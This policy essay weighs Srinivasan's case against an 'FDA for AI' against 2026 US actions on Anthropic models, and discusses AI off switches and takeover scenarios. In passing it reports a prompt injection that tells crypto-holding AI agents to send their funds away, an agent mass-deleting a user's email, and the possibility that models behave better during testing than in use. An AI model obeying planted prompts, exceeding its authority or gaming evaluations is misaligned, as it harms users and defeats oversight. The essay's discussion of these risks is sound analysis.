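Scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute where the pandemic virus came from. Grant money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did reach the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a nonprofit, EcoHealth Alliance. The NIH says the viruses in that project were too different to have become the pandemic virus, and many virologists think people caught it from animals at a market.

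Even if Srinivasan is right about Wuhan, the example fits badly with his critique of the FDA. He thinks FDA officials are too cautious because they are punished for visible disasters, yet he complains that officials gambled with millions of lives in the Wuhan case and nobody lost a job. Officials with the FDA's incentives would hold back good AI models, whereas officials who are never punished for disasters would let dangerous ones through. Perhaps officials are punished for what they allow companies to do, but not for what the government does itself. That would be a reason to keep an AI regulator well away from the agencies that fund and use AI, a possibility he doesn't discuss.

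### Leaving for India

Srinivasan thinks a government's AI rules will bind only its own citizens. He expects three spheres of technology: one under American rules, one under Chinese rules, and a decentralized one that answers to neither government. He argues that American regulation would slow down only the Americans, because China can order its people to supply training data and decentralized developers can ignore copyright.

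This is his old idea of exit, and it suits AI better than medicine. Someone who wants a forbidden drug has to be able to travel to a country that allows it. But once a developer publishes an AI model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with a powerful enough computer can run it. American restrictions can also drive away customers. In 2026 the US government temporarily put export controls on models from the AI company Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) reported that customers, especially in Europe, were looking for fallbacks, while more American businesses were talking about open-source models.

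On the other hand, American companies made nearly all of the strongest models in 2023, so a rule that bound only them would have covered most of the models it was meant to cover. How long that would help depends on how quickly others catch up. In a conference talk, *Personal, Private, Programmable*, Srinivasan (2026) said open-weight models were "only a few months behind" the best closed ones. If he is right, the rule would delay a dangerous ability by only a few months, which is not worth much unless somebody uses the time to prepare for it.

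Srinivasan hopes that India will do for AI what it did for medicine. For decades India refused to honor Western drug patents, and its companies became very good at making cheap copies. He believes this is why India could make its own COVID-19 vaccine. He wants India to let developers train models on any film, song or book, and let Hollywood sue them in Indian courts.

That is a reasonable precedent for ignoring copyright, but a poor one for ignoring safety rules. India has its own drug regulator, and Indian companies need the FDA's approval to sell most medicines to Americans. Some of their exports to countries with weaker oversight have gone badly wrong. In 2022 the World Health Organization linked Indian cough syrups to the deaths of about 70 children in Gambia. It had found diethylene glycol in them, the same poison that was in Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937. (India's government disputed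 the link.)

### Can people switch it off?

Labenz's first objection was that all this treats AI as an ordinary technology. Suppose that in ten years AIs are faster and more robust than people and can do whole jobs, perhaps even run companies. People who worry about that would be relieved if the big dispute were over copyright in an Indian court.

Srinivasan replied that mathematics and physics limit what an AI could do. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to huge differences later, so even a very intelligent machine can't predict far ahead. It also can't forge a digital signature without the private key, a secret number that proves who someone is.

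He also thinks people could always turn an AI off. Apple, Google and Microsoft can send an update to a billion devices and shut down a rogue program. To survive without people, an AI would have to dig up ore, build data centers and defend them, which he thinks would take hundreds of millions of robots. It could try to persuade people to do the work, but they have interests of their own. If each of *n* followers can gain or lose from the plan, there are 2^*n* possible combinations of winners and losers, and the AI would have to keep the losers from defecting.

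Srinivasan kept asking Labenz, "what is the actuator?", meaning the thing that physically does the killing. He could think of only two. One was a person radicalized while typing into a chatbot, which he considers an ordinary terrorist threat. The other was a drone, but he said that by the time there are enough drones to matter, their owners will hold separate private keys, and no single AI will be able to control them all.

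Some of these limits are real but don't help much. An AI could outwit people without predicting next year's weather, which people can't predict either. Armies and companies get thousands of people with different interests to work together, mostly by paying them, and an AI with money could do the same. It might not even need to steal a private key. In *Coinbase must be concerned I'm at risk of running out of material*, White made fun of a tool from Srinivasan's former employer that lets AI agents hold and spend cryptocurrency on their own. She wrote a prompt telling the agents to send it all to her.

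His remedy also weakens the off switch, which is a bigger problem. He named Bitcoin as the closest thing to a program that nobody can turn off. It is hard to turn off because people all over the world run copies of it, and he wants them to run AI the same way. Although Apple can update its phones, nobody can recall a published model from every computer that has a copy.

He answered with a conjecture that open weights might always provide a way to defeat a model, because anyone who has them can search for inputs that make it fail. Researchers at the nonprofit FAR AI had beaten a superhuman Go program with a simple trick that a good human player would have seen through. But Srinivasan guessed that developers could probably make their systems less vulnerable to such tricks. People can also use the weights to remove a model's safeguards.

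The other protection he sees is that there will be many AIs. He calls this "polytheistic" AI and contrasts it with the fear of a single all-powerful machine, which he thinks owes a lot to the vengeful God of the Bible. He expects Americans, Chinese, Indians and others each to have AIs that reflect their own values, and these AIs to keep one another in check. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, also thinks many AIs are more likely than one, partly because competitors are so closely matched.

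They may well be right about that, but Labenz's main worry didn't depend on a single AI. He described AIs gradually taking over more of the economy until it no longer needs people, who then suffer as animals do when humans take over their habitat. Srinivasan expected something like this, at least as "massive economic disruption", but didn't see it as a threat to human survival. Rival AIs would protect people only as long as some of them, or their owners, had a reason to.

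### A virus kit in every home

Near the end, Labenz raised a second objection. He took Srinivasan's suspicions about Wuhan seriously and thought a laboratory leak quite possible. But if a few government laboratories can't handle dangerous viruses safely, he said, it would be absurd to send every home in the world a kit for altering them. He feared that people were doing the equivalent with AI by squeezing as much power as possible into models that anyone can run.

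Most of Srinivasan's earlier points about off switches and robots don't apply to this example. The AI doesn't need to be independent or want anything. It only has to help one of eight billion people make a terrible virus, which would then do the physical harm without any need for robots.

Earlier in the conversation, Srinivasan had played down the danger of engineered viruses, arguing that evolution has made the human immune system very good at fighting new ones. But he had also said that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a laboratory and killed millions of people. If that is true, the immune system is not nearly enough to protect people from such viruses.

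Srinivasan conceded to Labenz that one option being bad does not make the opposite one good. But he said that what matters is who carries out a plan, since ten founders may pitch the same social network and only one of them builds Facebook. He could imagine a government competent enough to regulate AI, but "it wouldn't be this government", which in his view has failed at everything it does.

That goes too far. The US government ordered 100 million doses of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine before anyone knew that it worked, and it did work. More importantly, Srinivasan never said what should happen to the kits. If the government is too incompetent to control them, either someone else has to or everyone gets one. His concession also changes the argument, because if a competent regulator could do some good, the dispute is partly about how to build one. His own experience of the FDA would be relevant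 to that.

### What he has said since

Srinivasan repeated much of this in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, an essay from around July 2025. He argues that AI is "amplified intelligence" because a person still has to tell it what to do and check the result. He says that agents, programs that use AI to carry out tasks, cannot set complex goals or properly verify their own work. In his view, the "killer AI" to worry about is the military drone, not the chatbot. He acknowledges that AI may overcome its present limits.

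AI has already overcome some of its limits. Labenz brought up agents in 2023 but admitted that they usually got stuck. Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Krebs on Security (2026) quotes a description of programmers who leave agents to fix code while they are away from their desks. The article also describes how Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, watched an agent start mass-deleting her email. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

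She did stop it, so Srinivasan could fairly say that the off switch worked. AI still depends on people for chips, electricity and repairs. But his claim that a person is always directing the AI looks much weaker now than when he made it, and the off switch is of little use to someone who isn't watching what the AI does.

In his 2026 talk, he predicted that people would eventually get an open-weight equivalent of Mythos, an Anthropic model that only selected companies could use at first, and that hackers would then break into almost anything they could in the cloud. He advised keeping files and AI models on one's own computer and sharing them mainly with people one trusts. This approach of letting the dangerous tool spread and strengthening the defenses is the nearest he has come to answering Labenz's question about the kits. It may work for software, which companies can sometimes repair within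 hours, but nobody can update eight billion immune systems that quickly.

He seems to have said little about AI licensing since 2023. He doesn't mention it in the essay or the talk. The published topics of his July 2025 interview on The a16z Show, *How AI Will Change Politics, War, and Money*, include a coming "anti-AI backlash" but not licensing. Licensing is also absent from the summary of a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises the Cost of Verification* (2026).

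Srinivasan had used the comparison with the FDA as a warning, but a White House adviser, Kevin Hassett, used it to argue for regulation. In May 2026 Hassett said that companies should release AI models once they had proved them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Fortune, 2026). Trump's order of June 2 did not go that far. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points to a clause saying that nothing in the order authorizes mandatory licensing. Srinivasan gave his talk later that month and mentioned neither the order nor Hassett's idea.

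## Would the case against the FDA apply to an AI regulator?

Hassett's comparison with drugs was not new. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license any AI project "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass specific tests before release, such as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape, and outside auditors would check the results. By May 2025 Altman had changed his mind, and he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

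In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. The paper proposed safety standards for frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), a duty to register and report on them, and some means of enforcement, which might include a license to release a model widely and possibly another to develop it. Emilia Javorsky, the physician who cites Frances Kelsey's handling of thalidomide as an example to follow, also wants companies to show that powerful AI is safe before releasing it to the public.

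A drug company already needs the FDA's go-ahead before it gives a new drug to its first volunteer, so a license to develop an AI model is less of a departure from medical regulation than it sounds. In *An FDA for AI?*, however, the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter and his coauthor Ezell (2024) point out that a failed drug does little harm sitting on a shelf, whereas a thief could steal an unreleased model and use it.

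"An FDA for AI?" defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto that depends on the results. Biden's 2023 executive order included some testing but no veto. A veto encourages testing, because a company that needs permission will test more than it otherwise would. A company that expects to need permission again also has a reason to behave well.

### Who takes the risk?

Srinivasan's slogan for drugs, "your body, your choice", covers someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and accepts that the answer may be wrong. It doesn't cover the dangers that most worry advocates of licensing. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients haven't agreed to the risk, and neither has anyone who catches an engineered virus. Srinivasan already treats vaccines as a hard case for this reason.

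Much of AI's everyday use falls in between. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the organizations that buy an AI system from the people they use it on. Job applicants, for example, have no say in which software an employer chooses to screen their applications.

His liberty argument is therefore a good reason not to let an AI regulator restrict the risks people take for themselves, but not a reason to go without a regulator for the risks they impose on other people.

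### What can a test find?

A patient who takes a drug ten years after its trial gets the same molecule the volunteers took. But people can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after its release, and either may make it more dangerous. A regulator would have to decide how much a model must change to count as a new one. For medical devices that contain AI, the FDA can approve a maker's planned updates in advance, but that doesn't help with changes other people make to published weights.

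Measuring the danger is harder still. Researchers know which harms drugs tend to cause, such as liver damage, and can count how often they occur in a few thousand fairly typical patients. The harm from an AI model may depend on the most skilled and malicious of its millions of users, whom a typical sample won't include, so testers have to act as attackers themselves, a practice called red-teaming.

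Anthropic's model Fable 5 shows how little testing before launch can settle. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US and British governments and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch and found no general method of defeating them. Three days after the launch, US officials ordered restrictions, apparently because someone had shown them a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic considered the finding minor and may have been right, but the tests had not settled the officials' question.

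Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They add that a model might behave better during a test than in use. They think the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk is perhaps the most important obstacle to an FDA for AI.

AI Now thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications much better than the general models they are built on. A hospital can compare an X-ray-reading program with radiologists, but nobody can list in advance everything a general model might do. For those models, AI Now suggests looking at bank regulation, where the worry is that one failure will spread.

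AI Now also builds on Amy Kapczynski's point about drug research to argue that a regulator's job is to produce information as well as to keep products safe. On this view, the poor state of AI testing is a reason to start requiring tests.

This argument has some merit, but it supports compulsory testing and disclosure more than a veto. AI Now itself says that documentation requirements alone would be a large improvement. The FDA also did not create the science by demanding it. Carpenter and Ezell write that the agency's standards developed alongside advances in pharmacology and cancer research, many of them made elsewhere. If an AI agency demanded proof of safety before anyone knew how to provide it, companies would probably learn to produce paperwork that looked convincing but didn't show their systems were safe.

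### Recall and delay

The FDA has much less power once a drug is on sale. One study that Carpenter and Ezell cite looked at drugs approved in 2008 and found that five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised. This is one reason to check drugs before they go on sale.

An AI model is much easier to recall than a drug if its developer controls the computers it runs on, but impossible to recall once its weights are public. Anthropic received the government's letter about Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. and had to cut off every customer at once, which it could do because it controlled the computers running the model. The case for review before release is therefore strongest for open-weight models, the kind Srinivasan most wants people to have.

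What about the cost of waiting? Suppose that an average new model would save 1,000 lives a month, mostly through better medical advice, and that one model in 100 would cause a disaster that kills a million people. A test that catches one in ten of the disastrous models saves an average of 1,000 lives for each model tested, so it is worth a delay of one month. A test that catches half of them is worth five months. (The numbers are invented, and the test never fails a safe model.)

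Srinivasan could have made this argument, and it is better than the ones he did make. If the tests are poor, a long review is hard to justify even when the danger is very large. But the result depends heavily on how bad the disaster might be. If it would kill a billion people, even the poor test would justify a delay of 1,000 months. Carpenter and Ezell warn regulators against choosing the strictest rule merely because someone can imagine the end of the world. Their warning is sensible, but regulators would still have to decide how probable such a disaster is.

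Delaying a model's public release can also make it less dangerous. While Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, selected companies could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software. Delay rarely makes a drug less dangerous, and most patients get no benefit from a drug while it awaits approval.

### Who would benefit from a license?

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson argued against licensing in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They called it a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation" that could make the United States lose its lead in computing. As with drugs, there is also a worry that a license may protect the incumbent firms it is supposed to restrain.

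The FDA's record gives some support to Thierer and Chilson's fear that licensing would leave the AI industry with few firms. AI Now, which is far more sympathetic to regulation, calls the agency a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation may work only in an industry with few firms, because officials can't watch hundreds of them. If so, licensing would work best in the kind of market that Thierer and Chilson fear.

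Libertarian critics often prefer lawsuits and self-regulation. Carpenter and Ezell reply that these can exist alongside approval, as they do in medicine. Lawsuits also do little to deter a company from taking a risk so large that it could never pay the damages.

The big AI companies have not all acted as if they wanted a license. Altman asked for one and then opposed it. Trump's June 2026 order shortened a proposed government review of new models from 90 days to 30, which Politico called the industry's "latest victory" against heavier oversight, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Training a frontier model already costs more than most startups can raise, so a license for those models alone would shut out few startups, but one that also covered much smaller models could shut out many more.

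### Where to draw the line

Biden's order set the threshold at 10^26 operations. California and New York later used the same figure in their laws on frontier models.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less computation than this to train. He said that better algorithms had improved models more than additional computation had in recent years, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation Anthropic used.

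This weakens the argument that a fixed threshold would become stricter as companies used more computation. Three years after Biden's order, its threshold would still have missed most of Anthropic's new models. Other companies' models may have crossed it more often, but a safety rule isn't much use if it misses some of the best models.

Officials who wanted to catch those models would have to lower the threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, they would have to cut the threshold from 10^26 operations to about 4 × 10^24 within three years, and by then many small companies could afford to train a model that size. This would be a better example for Srinivasan than the income tax, because officials could keep tightening the rule without wanting more power than they had at the start.

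Trump's order avoids the problem by using hacking ability as the measure instead of computation. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of that ability, and the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered". Hacking ability is much closer to the actual danger than computation is. But a company can't look up a classified threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have moved it.

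### What the government required in 2026

After Mythos appeared in April, the White House asked Anthropic not to give it to more customers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the White House apparently did so because officials feared that the wrong people would get access to its hacking skills and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both more customers and the government. The officials had no legal authority to enforce the request. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

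In May, the month of Hassett's remark, Google, Microsoft and other companies agreed to let the government examine their models for national security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 but canceled the event. He told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026).

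Under the order Trump signed on June 2, companies may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump disclaimed mandatory licensing in section 3(c), but the disclaimer applies only to what "this section" authorizes. Another clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used one of those powers. In a letter to Anthropic, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), he required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The company could not readily tell which users were foreign, so it shut both models off for everyone.

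The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. The government's reasons were not entirely clear. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Lutnick had cited the risk of military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia using the models. In Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), an unnamed official said Anthropic had handled concerns about Fable recklessly. Anthropic replied that other public models could do what worried the government.

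If Anthropic was right, the order was a false rejection, but its victims knew at once what they had lost, unlike those FDA critics usually describe. Customers would have had much less to complain about if officials had stopped the models before launch, as an FDA for AI would. In late June the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls altogether. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to look for and address security risks.

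The license requirement lasted 18 days and was the only clearly binding federal restriction on releasing an AI model that year. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also put a model through government reviews, which the company said were not sustainable. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, companies might reasonably have wondered how voluntary such reviews were.

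In early July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, said there would be no "FDA for AI" and no formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of it as "police yourselves".

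Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted much more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law requiring risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The law would let the government block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture".

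### Did a small rule grow?

Srinivasan could argue that some of this supports his case. The administration had promised to leave AI alone, but in about six weeks it went from asking for favors to threatening prosecution. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Schneider (2026) in *Emergency Pod* that the episode showed the supposedly voluntary regime was mandatory in practice. The government's concern about its own supply of Mythos also fits Srinivasan's claim that officials want control of AI more than safety.

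The reporting rule Srinivasan attacked used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Fifteen months later, in January 2025, Biden's Commerce Department used the same threshold in a licensing rule, announcing that companies would need a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is a strong example of the slippery slope for his case, although the next administration chose not to enforce the licensing rule.

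Lutnick's letter relied on export-control powers that long predate modern AI. It did not develop from either rule, and Trump had already revoked the reporting order. The pressure came mainly from officials alarmed by what Mythos could do, not from doctors and lawyers protecting their incomes, as Srinivasan had predicted. The controls later ended, which supports Carpenter and Ezell's remark that there is "no unidirectionality to regulation".

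Transformer argues that officials improvised because Congress had given them no proper way to act, and this explanation fits the details better. The government had no public standard for deciding when a model was too dangerous, and Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the June controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). McGuire said the administration was dealing with real security problems but in a "pretty ad hoc way".

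But a licensing law would not necessarily have prevented the letter. The FDA has a detailed statute, and critics still accuse it of favoring companies that please the White House. If Congress had created an AI agency in 2025 without changing the export laws, the agency could have approved Fable 5 on Tuesday and Lutnick could still have sent his letter on Friday. Anthropic said in June that it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. To create that process, Congress would have to limit officials' existing powers as well as give them new ones.
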